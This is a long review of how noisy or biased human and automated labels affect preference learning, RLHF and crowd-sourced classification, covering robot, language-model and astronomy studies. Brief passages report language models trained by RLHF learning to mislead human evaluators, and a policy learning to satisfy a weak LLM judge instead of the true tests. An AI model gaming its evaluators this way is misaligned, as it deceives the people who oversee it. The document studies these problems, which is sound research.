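- **Short-sightedness:** it judges only the last part of each clip.
- **Mistakes:** it flips the correct label with a fixed probability.
- **Skipping:** it gives no label if both clips are poor.
- **Ties:** it calls two clips equal if their quality is similar.

Random choices and mistakes are independent errors. Skipping and ties withhold information but don't favour the worse clip. Short-sightedness is the only systematic bias. If a robot falls over early in a clip and ends on its feet, the short-sighted teacher overlooks the fall every time, and more labels from that teacher won't correct the error.

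Errors that average out over many labels can still do serious damage when labels are scarce. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, cite Lee's finding that flipping 10% of the labels can dramatically reduce performance. In their own experiments, the robot first explores without any labels, then switches to a reward model trained on comparisons. They write that if this model has learned from noisy labels, it can guide the policy so poorly that the policy loses what it gained from exploring.

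### Discarding suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues address this by filtering the labels. Suppose the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%. A flipped label then gets at most 10%, so its loss is at least 2.3, while a correct label's loss is at most 0.11. The method drops labels whose loss exceeds a threshold set in this way, plus a tolerance that shrinks during training. If the model gives a label a probability below 1 in 1,000, the method reverses it and keeps it. Cheng and colleagues report that this method significantly outperformed existing ones on simulated robot tasks with flipped labels.

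A model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward models in a circle, where each passes the 60% of labels it rates most plausible to the next. The paper tests this on pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering, with up to 40% of labels flipped. At 40%, success rates were as high as 90%. But the robots also learned from one to three expert demonstrations, which made up between a quarter and a half of each training batch and contained no flipped labels. On the button task, both the filtering and the demonstration improved the results.

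Both methods flag a label as an error when it disagrees with a model trained on the same labels. This works if the errors are scattered, because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. But if annotators nearly always prefer fast movements to safe ones, the model learns to predict that preference and assigns the lowest probability to the few labels that favour safety. The filter would then discard the labels that could have corrected the bias.

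### How much noise a language model tolerates

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models, on summarising Reddit posts and on replying helpfully in conversation. They used the scores of a reward model with 11 billion parameters to decide which of two responses was better. A smaller model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers grouped these at random into four pairs and labelled each pair according to the reward model's scores. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the smaller model with DPO. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of the same model before DPO.

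Raising the flip rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, but completely random labels left the model slightly worse than it started.

The curve's shape fits the proofs about flipped labels, in which a label's value is proportional to the square of the annotators' advantage over random guessing. A large dataset can lose five-sixths of its information at 30% noise and still have enough left, but at 45% noise only a hundredth remains.

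Gao and colleagues compared three ways of corrupting preference labels. The first flipped labels at random. The second chose the preferred response using Bradley–Terry probabilities, with an adjustable amount of randomness. The third added a random error to each response's score before comparing the scores. All three did about the same harm at the same flip rate, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters, not the type.

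That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because all three rules produce errors that are unrelated from one pair to the next. Even the errors in the scores are unrelated, since each response appears in only one pair and an error in its score can affect only one label. Gao and colleagues meant the rule with errors in the scores to represent an imperfect reward model, but a real reward model that overrates long responses would make errors in the same direction on thousands of pairs.

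Two general methods for preventing a model from fitting noise did not improve results. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't help and sometimes made things worse. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly reduced the win rate. Discarding low-confidence labels, however, helped with some types of noise.

### Corrected and uncorrected losses

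A more recent comparison, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tests losses that allow for flips. Their own loss builds the flips into the predicted probability, an option that Chowdhury and colleagues had considered and rejected for robust DPO. Apart from a constant, the loss on a label is

−ln[(1−ε) × P(label) + ε × P(reverse label)]

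where P is the model's probability for the unflipped preference and ε is the assumed flip rate.

This loss also acts as a gradual filter. In ordinary training, the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability have the most effect. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, a label has the most effect under the new loss when the model gives it a probability of one third, and almost none when that probability is near zero.

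Wang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. To test a reward model, they used it to choose the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared the chosen response with an ordinary one from the starting model. To test a DPO policy, they used GPT-5 to compare its responses with the starting model's. The table averages the win rates over the four combinations of model and dataset. It includes IPO, a variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the two responses and does not account for flips.

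| Training loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward model, robust | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Reward model, flips in the prediction | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO, ordinary | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| DPO, conservative | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| DPO, robust | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
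| DPO, flips in the prediction | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

With 40% added label flips, the loss that accounts for flips in its predictions beats the ordinary loss by 8.5 points for reward models and 17 points for DPO. Conservative DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, as expected, since it shrinks a preference that the flips have already weakened.

The original labels already contain errors, so the first column does not represent clean data. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, adding 20% and 40% flips raises the total flip rate to 35% and 45%. The corrected losses may therefore do better in the first column because they account for those errors. But IPO achieves at least half of that improvement over DPO without assuming a flip rate, so some of the benefit probably comes from preventing the policy from becoming overconfident.

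The ranking of the methods is also less certain than the averages suggest. On summaries with 40% added flips, another robust method, Dr. DPO, gave the Llama model a win rate of 82.9%, compared with 77.2% for Wang and colleagues' loss. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right solution if the assumed flip rate is too high. Their proof assumes that an ideal annotator would always prefer the same response in a given pair, so certainty is the right answer and overshooting does no harm. In the earlier calculation, the true preference was 90%, and assuming 30% flips instead of 20% pushed the estimate towards certainty. When people really are split 90–10, assuming too high a rate preserves the order of the two responses but loses the strength of the preference.

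### Flipping a grader's results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the results of an automated grader. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the grader ran three tests on each program. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the model failed to present its code in the required format.

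The results for one problem form a grid with a row for each of 16 programs and a column for each of three tests. Plesner and colleagues corrupted this grid in four ways, each with a 10% chance of a flip. They measured the final reward on 90 other problems with the uncorrupted tests. Training without corruption reached a reward of 0.884.

| What flips together | Final reward, Qwen3 8B | Runs |
|---|---|---|
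| A single test result | 0.852 | 2 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 2 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 | 2 |
| The whole grid | 0.883 | 6 |

Another model, GLM4 9B, also did better when flips affected the whole group of programs than when they affected programs separately, although three of its four settings had only one run.

It may seem odd that reversing an entire grid is the least harmful. GRPO, however, learns only from differences within a group. Suppose four programs earn rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Relative to the average of 1/2, they stand at +1/2, +1/6, −1/6 and −1/2. Flipping every test result turns the rewards into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so each of these differences changes sign but keeps its size. The standard deviation is unchanged, so the advantages are exactly reversed. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

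(1−p) × clean advantage − p × clean advantage = (1−2p) × clean advantage

Random flips weaken preference labels by the same factor. The average advantage therefore keeps its direction at any flip rate below 50%.

Flipping the results of individual programs can create differences where none existed. Suppose all 16 programs are correct, so comparing them teaches nothing. If a flip marks one of them as failing, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of −3.9, while the other 15 get +0.26 each. Training then pushes strongly against a correct program. Flipping the whole grid would have left all 16 equal.

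Plesner and colleagues tested the whole-grid flips at higher rates, with three to six runs per setting. The table gives the average reward over the last two evaluations that all the runs shared.

| Grids flipped | Late reward | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
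| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average stays within one point of clean training at every rate tested up to 20%, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of three or four points. At 50%, the average is lower than the 0.487 the model scored before training, and the runs varied so much that the interval extends beyond any possible reward.

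The 40% setting mainly made the model less reliable. Its first-attempt success rate peaked at 76%, compared with 81% after clean training, but both models solved 89% of problems at least once in 16 attempts.

Some of this tolerance may have little to do with learning to program. Plesner and colleagues never corrupted the penalty for badly formatted answers, and early in training the model often ran out of space before presenting any code, so it could improve its score by learning the format even when the test results were very noisy. The reversal argument is also exact only for groups without format penalties, and only before GRPO applies clipping, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

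In two further runs, language models judged whether each program would pass the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final reward was 0.869, close to clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's approvals were wrong. One run per judge isn't enough to establish exactly what went wrong, but the results fit a policy that was learning to satisfy the judge instead of the tests.

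### Tests that miss the same bug every time

Weak software tests are a natural example of persistent error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured its effect in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. The programming benchmark MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more.

Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, using the same 250 problems. He then scored both sets with extra tests on 292 other problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, five runs of each kind and 400 training steps, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper 95% limit on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin he had set beforehand. But training raised scores by only about two to three points, so a loss of 0.75 would be a sizeable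 part of the gain.

The errors were concentrated in certain problems. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and flagged the problems where programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 flagged problems, 46% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Improving the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of these false passes.

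A program that fails the extra tests isn't always wrong, since those tests have faults too. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes and confirmed that about 48% contained wrong code. Two other small models showed the same concentration of errors.

Zhang concludes that training rewarded the models' existing mistakes but didn't teach them to exploit the tests, which would explain why errors that never average out did so little harm. The share of rewards going to false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced many of the same wrong outputs. He also found no growth in this share in an 800-step experiment on the other two models, though for one of them the experiment could have missed a moderate rise.

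The direction of the errors probably matters too. The original tests rarely reject a correct program. Only about 1% of the programs that earned a reward from the extra tests failed the original ones. A wrong program that passes therefore earns the same reward as a correct one, but not more, and Youden's index stays positive. The tests give wrong programs an advantage only when the model writes no correct ones, which happened in 12% of the groups that contained any passing program. People who prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth make a worse error, because they rank the wrong answer above the right one.

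### Why fresh flips can't represent a blind spot

Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. In training, each problem came up about 33 times, with a new random draw each time. At a 20% flip rate, about seven of those 33 grids were reversed and 26 were correct, so the correct ones outweighed the reversed ones. A grader with a blind spot on a problem would be wrong all 33 times.

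Two groups of annotators with the same flip rate can lead to opposite results. Suppose the longer of two responses is better in 80% of pairs. One group recognises the better response but clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. The other always chooses the longer response, so its flip rate is also 20%. A system can learn to recognise quality from enough of the first group's labels, but the second group's labels fit a preference for length perfectly.

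The remedies that work for the first group fail for the second. A loss that assumes 20% flips makes the preference for length stronger. A filter removes nothing, because every label fits that preference. Checking the system against held-out labels is misleading, because a system that has learned length predicts all of the second group's labels, while a system that has learned quality can predict only 80% of the first group's.

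Some methods developed on random flips still help with natural errors. Huang and colleagues also used comparisons from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged images of the robot and was wrong in up to 40% of cases. On the drawer task, their method's success rate was more than 40 percentage points higher than that of the alternatives, although the robot again had error-free demonstrations to learn from.

The most direct test is to simulate recurring errors. Zhang describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which a grader systematically accepted certain wrong answers. Unlike random errors, these had effects ranging from a lower plateau to a complete collapse of training. The damage depended on which wrong answers the grader accepted, not on its overall error rate.

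## Experiments with real annotators

Researchers choose the rule by which simulated annotators err, but with real people they have to infer it. They can compare people's answers with a reference, or ask the same question twice and compare the two answers. Neither check is fully reliable, because a reference can miss what people care about, and an annotator may see a difference between two questions that look identical to a researcher.

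### Close comparisons and clear ones

Many of the proofs about searching and sorting assume the same error rate for every comparison, while the Bradley–Terry model makes errors rarer as the gap between two items grows. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's answers depend on that gap. Five participants each watched 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and chose the one closer to a target posture, shown in a third video, or answered "can't decide". The videos in each pair differed in the robot's body height and tilt, and each answer took about seven seconds.

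The researchers added up each posture's errors in height and tilt, scaled to the range of possible values, and counted the posture with the smaller total as the right answer. Participants chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time when the two totals were nearly equal, and never when they differed by more than 0.4, which is roughly the difference between the exact target posture and one that is 16 cm too high and tilted by 4°. Over 80% of answers were right at every level of difficulty, and all were right when the difference exceeded 0.3.

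These results rule out a constant flip rate, at least for this task. The flip rate also understates how hard the closest pairs were, because annotators could answer "can't decide". If everyone who did so on those pairs had guessed instead, with the other answers 80% right, overall accuracy would have been about 62%, a flip rate of 38%. Offering the option therefore keeps the flip rate of the remaining answers below 20%, but leaves many close pairs unordered. Some of those pairs have no correct order. For example, a level robot 8 cm too high and a robot at the right height but tilted by 4° are equally far from the target by this measure, so "can't decide" is the correct reply.

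*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 1.5-second clips of simulated robots turning a dial, hammering a nail and walking. The reference was the total reward the robot earned in each clip. As the difference in reward between two clips grew, people answered more of the questions and agreed with the reference more often. The test was small, with 20 comparisons at each of three difficulty levels in each of three runs.

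Mu and colleagues did the labelling themselves, following written instructions that listed the parts of the reward in order of priority. For the walking robot, they first chose the clip in which it stood more stably. If the clips tied on stability, they chose the one with faster or smoother movement, and if they still tied, the one with the more upright posture. People without such instructions would probably agree with the reward less often. Even a labeller who followed the instructions perfectly could contradict the reward, because it combines all the parts into one number. A clip in which the robot stands slightly more stably but moves much more slowly wins under the instructions but may lose under the reward.

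### Choosing questions people can answer

Selecting the pairs a system is least certain about may produce poor labels if people judge close comparisons badly. Mu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing questions for the walking task. OPRL, an existing method, trains several reward models and selects the pairs on which they disagree most. CLARIFY learns from earlier questions which pairs people can tell apart, favours pairs similar to those, and only then selects by disagreement. Each method had three runs of 100 questions each.

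| | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people answered | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that matched the reference | 67% | 87% |
| Total reward earned by the trained robot | 266 | 421 |

In the proofs, the information in a label grows with the square of the margin by which the annotator's accuracy exceeds chance. By that rule, and counting skipped questions as providing no information, a CLARIFY question provided about six times as much information as an OPRL question. The comparison is rough because the answer to an easy question may repeat what the system has already learned. The labellers were also testing their own method, which may have influenced their answers.

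In a simulation with a scripted teacher that skipped close pairs, choosing only the clearest pairs lowered the success rate on the dial task from 78% to 61%. Mu and colleagues suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another, so the system had too little variety to learn from.

In other runs with the scripted teacher, choosing questions well reduced the number needed. On the dial task, CLARIFY reached a 59.5% success rate after 100 questions, while a plain reward model needed 2,000 to reach 59.0%. On a task in which the robot sweeps an object into a target area, CLARIFY did better with 500 questions than the plain model with 2,000.

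The system may also have to create pairs of clips that people can tell apart. A robot that keeps adjusting one policy produces clips that look alike. Kadokawa and colleagues train a new policy from scratch each time they update the reward model, and reward it for behaving in ways people can distinguish from earlier policies. They tested this with simulated annotators who skipped any pair whose difference was below the level at which all five participants could decide. Methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to reach the target posture within 2,000 questions. The new method succeeded, but needed more than three times as many questions without the reward for distinguishable behaviour.

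*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (Branson, Wah and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that identified birds from 200 species by asking people about visible features, such as the colour of the belly. The people answering were Mechanical Turk workers, not experts, and they were often wrong. The system therefore kept a probability for every species instead of ruling any out, as probabilistic bisection does for places on a list. It needed an average of 11.1 yes-or-no questions to reach the right species. It would have needed only 7.6 if every answer had been correct and every question had split the candidates in half.

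When the system analysed the photograph with computer vision first, the average fell to 6.4. The vision software was unreliable by itself, but it gave the species unequal starting probabilities, which shortened the search.

### The same question twice

Difficulty doesn't determine whether an error is independent or persistent. Telling the two apart requires repeated questions, which few datasets contain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the nearest equivalent in two public datasets. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot in PluriHarms, both on a scale of about 100 points.

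The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 20% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 36% |

They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The 56% figure is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, and is much closer to the 55% that an appendix gives for a far larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. PRISM asked people to score several models' answers side by side, so that pool probably includes many pairs in which different models answered the same prompt, and scoring different answers differently is not an error.

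The same problem affects the smaller pool. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In these 44 cases, people did score the same thing twice, and each person's two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues judge that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report. Survey researchers have called such answers non-attitudes since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random between interviews. In another 14 cases, Ghafouri and colleagues think people formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 points, and later 54, to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model,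 perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These categories depend on the researchers' reading of the content, since nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. The 44 cases also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated 68% of their choices, is small but better suited to measuring that.

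### Real differences or errors

The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts, which 100 people scored. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that the two prompts really differ in four of the pairs. In one of these, the first prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asks the same about teenagers. A careful annotator might well score these prompts differently, but the count of 240 inconsistencies includes such cases. In about 106 of the 240, the scores differed in the direction that the researchers considered right.

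The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair equivalent. For these pairs, about 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points.

| Subject of the pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
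| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Large differences were about equally common in the second and third pairs, but they affected the average very differently. For the app, people's scores shifted in both directions, and the shifts nearly cancelled out. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and asking more people would only measure that drop more precisely. A system trained on such scores could learn to treat the same dangerous request as more acceptable when it is worded differently.

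Annotators may also have seen a real difference between the two reactor prompts, which a single researcher had judged equivalent. One mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. But this difference seems too subtle to justify the most extreme case, in which one person scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

### What filtering annotators changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That sounds like strong evidence that bad annotators distort the labels, but it depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

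inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / average variance of as many of their scores drawn at random

This measure does not use repeated questions. Suppose the privacy theme contains one harmless prompt and one very harmful one. Someone who scores them 5 and 90 looks inconsistent, while someone who scores both 80 without reading them looks perfectly consistent. Results from the researchers' statistical model also suggest this weakness. Of the variance in the measure that personal traits do not explain, about half comes from differences between themes and only about a ninth from differences between people.

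The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the scale may explain some of this link, because a person who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has a high average and little room for variance.

The number of reversed verdicts also needs careful interpretation. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and took each panel's majority. Panels of the more consistent annotators reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, and panels of the less consistent annotators reversed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 reversals would be 11%. The headline figure is close to what one gets by adding the two counts.

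Small panels are unstable in any case. If 55% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will agree with them only 59% of the time. Both halves of the annotators produced reversals, which suggests that part of the effect comes from changing the panel, whoever is on it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They found no easy way to screen annotators in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent a person would be. Testing consistency directly by repeating items is cheap, though. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would cost $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20 repeats, an estimated consistency rate of 80% would have a standard error of nine percentage points, which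 is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random but not to rank the other annotators.

### When most labels contradict the reference

People disagreed most with a reference on Adroit, a benchmark in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target angle. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of the labels in one set of human labels for this task, and 55% in another, contradicted the benchmark's own reward.

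Yang and colleagues attribute this to human error. They support that explanation with a test on a simulated four-legged robot, where every method they tried did worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. But carelessness alone can't explain a rate above 50%. Someone who clicks at random contradicts the reference half the time on average, and any attention to the task should lower that rate. Chance might explain the excess if the sets are small. With 100 labels, guessing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time and 55 or more about 18% of the time.

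The other explanation is that people judged something that the reward over a short clip doesn't capture. Suppose the pen starts near the target angle in one clip and slowly drifts away, while in another it starts far off and the hand turns it most of the way there. The first clip may get more reward because the pen spends more time near the target, but a person judging the hand's skill would choose the second.

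The policies trained on these labels seem at first to support this explanation. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. If most of the labels had been wrong, the hand should have learned to avoid the target.

But the labels may have had little influence, because good recordings could produce a good policy even with wrong labels. Policies trained on a fixed set of recordings can do well with wrong rewards because the training keeps them close to the recorded behaviour. Researchers call this the survival instinct, and Yang and colleagues avoid a related set of benchmarks for their main tests because of it. For the pen task, their method also includes a term that makes the policy imitate the recordings. A third method scored only 4.5 and 14 with the same human labels, which Yang and colleagues attribute to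 its need for clips that appear in several comparisons.

A mismatch between the reward and what people judged, combined with considerable noise, seems more likely than error alone, but the published results aren't enough to tell. Training the same policies on random labels would show whether the human labels mattered. Asking several people about the same clips would separate the two explanations, because people who share a standard that differs from the reward would agree with each other much more than the half of the time expected from guessing. The same question remains open for the crowd-sourced labels in Zhou and Biyik's study, which none of the five methods could predict.

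The answer matters to developers because, if the reward misses something, treating the labels as mistakes would discard what people were trying to teach the system.

### Training annotators to fit the model

A developer can try to get people to answer as the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using two models of how people compare clips. In one, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In the other, they prefer the clip whose behaviour comes closer to the best possible from its starting point. In the pen example, people would choose the clip that starts near the target under the first model, and the clip in which the hand makes progress under the second.

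The researchers tried three interventions meant to change how people express what they want without changing what they want: showing people the quantities that the model uses, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects on how well people's choices fitted the intended model.

The first intervention is mainly of theoretical interest, because calculating those quantities requires the reward that the system is trying to learn. Training people and rewording the question are more practical. A developer could teach annotators with example tasks whose rewards are known, then ask them about the real task. However, people may learn to apply the rule instead of their own judgement. Their answers would then fit the model very well, but a good fit would no longer be evidence that the system had learned what they want.

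### When the system learns what people approve

In all these experiments, people judged outputs that nobody had optimised to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a system trained to win approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a language model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. Some outputs came from the model before RLHF and some from the model after it.

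RLHF made the model more convincing without making it more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the questions about texts and by 18 points on the programs. If the approval rate for right answers stays the same, Youden's index falls by the same amount. For example, if evaluators approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the index is 0.4. If they then approve 64% of wrong answers, the index drops to 0.16, and learning the same amount takes about six times as many labels.

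In 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the 2024 study's code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. Human evaluators may still become less accurate as a model learns to please them, but the 2024 figures are not a reliable estimate of how fast that happens. Plesner and colleagues' run with a small language model as judge suggests that the same thing can happen with an automated grader, but it doesn't measure how often people would be fooled in this way.

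## Records from deployed systems

Astronomers have used repeated labelling to look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are rare, and software that searches for them also picks out many spiral arms and other lookalikes. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a search in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of 430,000 images of the sky in eight months.

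### How Space Warps updated its probabilities

Volunteers looked at one image at a time and either clicked on a suspected lens or moved on. A click counted as a vote for "lens" and moving on as a vote for "not". Nobody saw the same image twice, so all the votes on an image came from different people. The system worked as follows:

1. It mixed in test images with known answers. Some contained simulated lenses, and others were real images in which experts had found no lens. At first two images in five were tests, and the share fell to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience. After each test image, volunteers learned whether they had been right.
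2. It used these answers to estimate a confusion matrix for each volunteer, from the share of simulated lenses they spotted and the share of empty images they passed over. Both shares started at 50%, so a newcomer's votes had almost no effect.
3. It gave every sky image a starting probability of 0.0002, because the team expected about 100 lenses in the whole survey.
4. After each vote, it updated the image's probability by Bayes' rule, using that volunteer's confusion matrix.
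5. It retired images whose probability fell below one in ten million. Images that rose above 0.95 became candidates but stayed on the site so that more people could see them.

Suppose every volunteer is right 90% of the time, both on images with a lens and on images without one. Each "lens" vote then multiplies the odds that the image contains a lens by nine, and each "not" vote divides them by nine.

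| Votes so far | Probability if all say "lens" | Probability if all say "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.18% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1 in 405,000 |
| 3 | 13% | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 4 | 57% | 1 in 33 million |
| 5 | 92% | |
| 6 | 99% | |

Six unanimous "lens" votes raise the probability that an image contains a lens to more than 0.95, and four unanimous "not" votes retire the image. Accepting a lens takes more votes because the starting probability is low.

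Volunteers who are right 90% of the time will sometimes disagree, which raises the average to about 7.5 votes for an image with a lens and five for one without. Marshall and colleagues report that images typically needed around ten votes, so real votes must have been less informative than in this example. If everyone were right 80% of the time, an image without a lens would need ten votes on average.

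The system also collected far more votes than it used. It ran the analysis once a night, and in the first few days volunteers made about 10,000 classifications an hour, so they kept voting on images that had already crossed a threshold. Marshall and colleagues calculate that 3.7 million of the 10.8 million classifications, or about nine per image, would have been enough to retire all the images. Updating after every vote would have avoided the other two-thirds.

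### What the simulated lenses showed

The first stage reduced the 430,000 images to 3,381. About 2,000 volunteers then examined these more slowly, with harder test images.

In both stages, the system recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses while accepting very few of the empty test images. The team also reanalysed the votes as if every volunteer were right 75% of the time, which amounts to a simple vote count. Recovery then stayed below 80% in the first stage and below 60% in the second, whatever threshold they chose. Since the votes were the same, the difference comes from the weights. The difference may be slightly exaggerated, because the simulated lenses used to measure recovery were also used to set the weights.

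Equal weights probably did badly because skill varied so much across the crowd. Almost everyone who classified many images was skilled, while newcomers ranged widely in ability. Fitting all the confusion matrices and image probabilities together, much as Dawid and Skene proposed, changed little in the first stage and may have helped slightly in the second.

The system recovered 90% of the simulated lenses, which is good for a search like this but doesn't fit the system's own probabilities. For an image's probability of containing a lens to fall from 0.0002 to one in ten million, its odds must shrink by a factor of 2,000. If the confusion matrices were right and the volunteers erred independently, that could happen to at most one lens in 2,000. Some of the roughly 10% of simulated lenses that the system missed may have been undecided rather than rejected, but rejections at anything like that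 rate are far too common to be due to chance.

Marshall and colleagues inspected a sample of missed lenses and attributed about 60% of the misses to statistical noise, in which many inexperienced volunteers each moved the probability a little, almost at random. Steps of the right size would rarely have added up to a rejection. Some were probably too large, because the average volunteer had seen only 29 test images, too few to estimate a confusion matrix accurately.

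The model also assumes that a volunteer is equally likely to spot every lens. Suppose volunteers spot 90% of lenses overall but only 30% of faint ones. About 70% of the votes on a faint lens will then be "not", and the system, which still treats each vote as 90% accurate, will reject the lens after about ten votes. Collecting more votes doesn't correct the error, because volunteers tend to miss the same lenses.

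### What happened with real lenses

In a second paper titled *Space Warps*, More, Verma and colleagues (2015) checked the search against 59 lenses that two automated searches had already found in the same survey. The first stage recovered 39 of them (66%), and 34 remained after the second.

The team had deliberately left out simulated lenses that would be hard to see, which helps explain why recovery was so much higher on the test images. Many of the real lenses that volunteers missed were small and faint, and the glare of the foreground galaxy hid them. One of the automated searches had subtracted that glare, but it was still present in the images the volunteers saw.

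The missed lenses had received about as many votes as the others, but fewer of their votes came from people whose answers carried much weight. When More and colleagues reran the analysis using only votes that had moved the probability a lot, and lowered the acceptance threshold to 0.1, they recovered about a third of the missed lenses. They expect such a change would also let in more false candidates.

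Even 66% may be too high an estimate for lenses nobody had found before. Labels on the project's discussion forum identified the images that contained known candidates, and volunteers could read them before voting. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may therefore not be strictly independent.

A later search used sharper and deeper images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) survey. About 6,000 volunteers made 2.5 million classifications of some 288,000 galaxies in two months (Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues, 2020, *Survey of gravitationally lensed objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)*). This time volunteers also saw versions of the images with the foreground galaxy's light removed.

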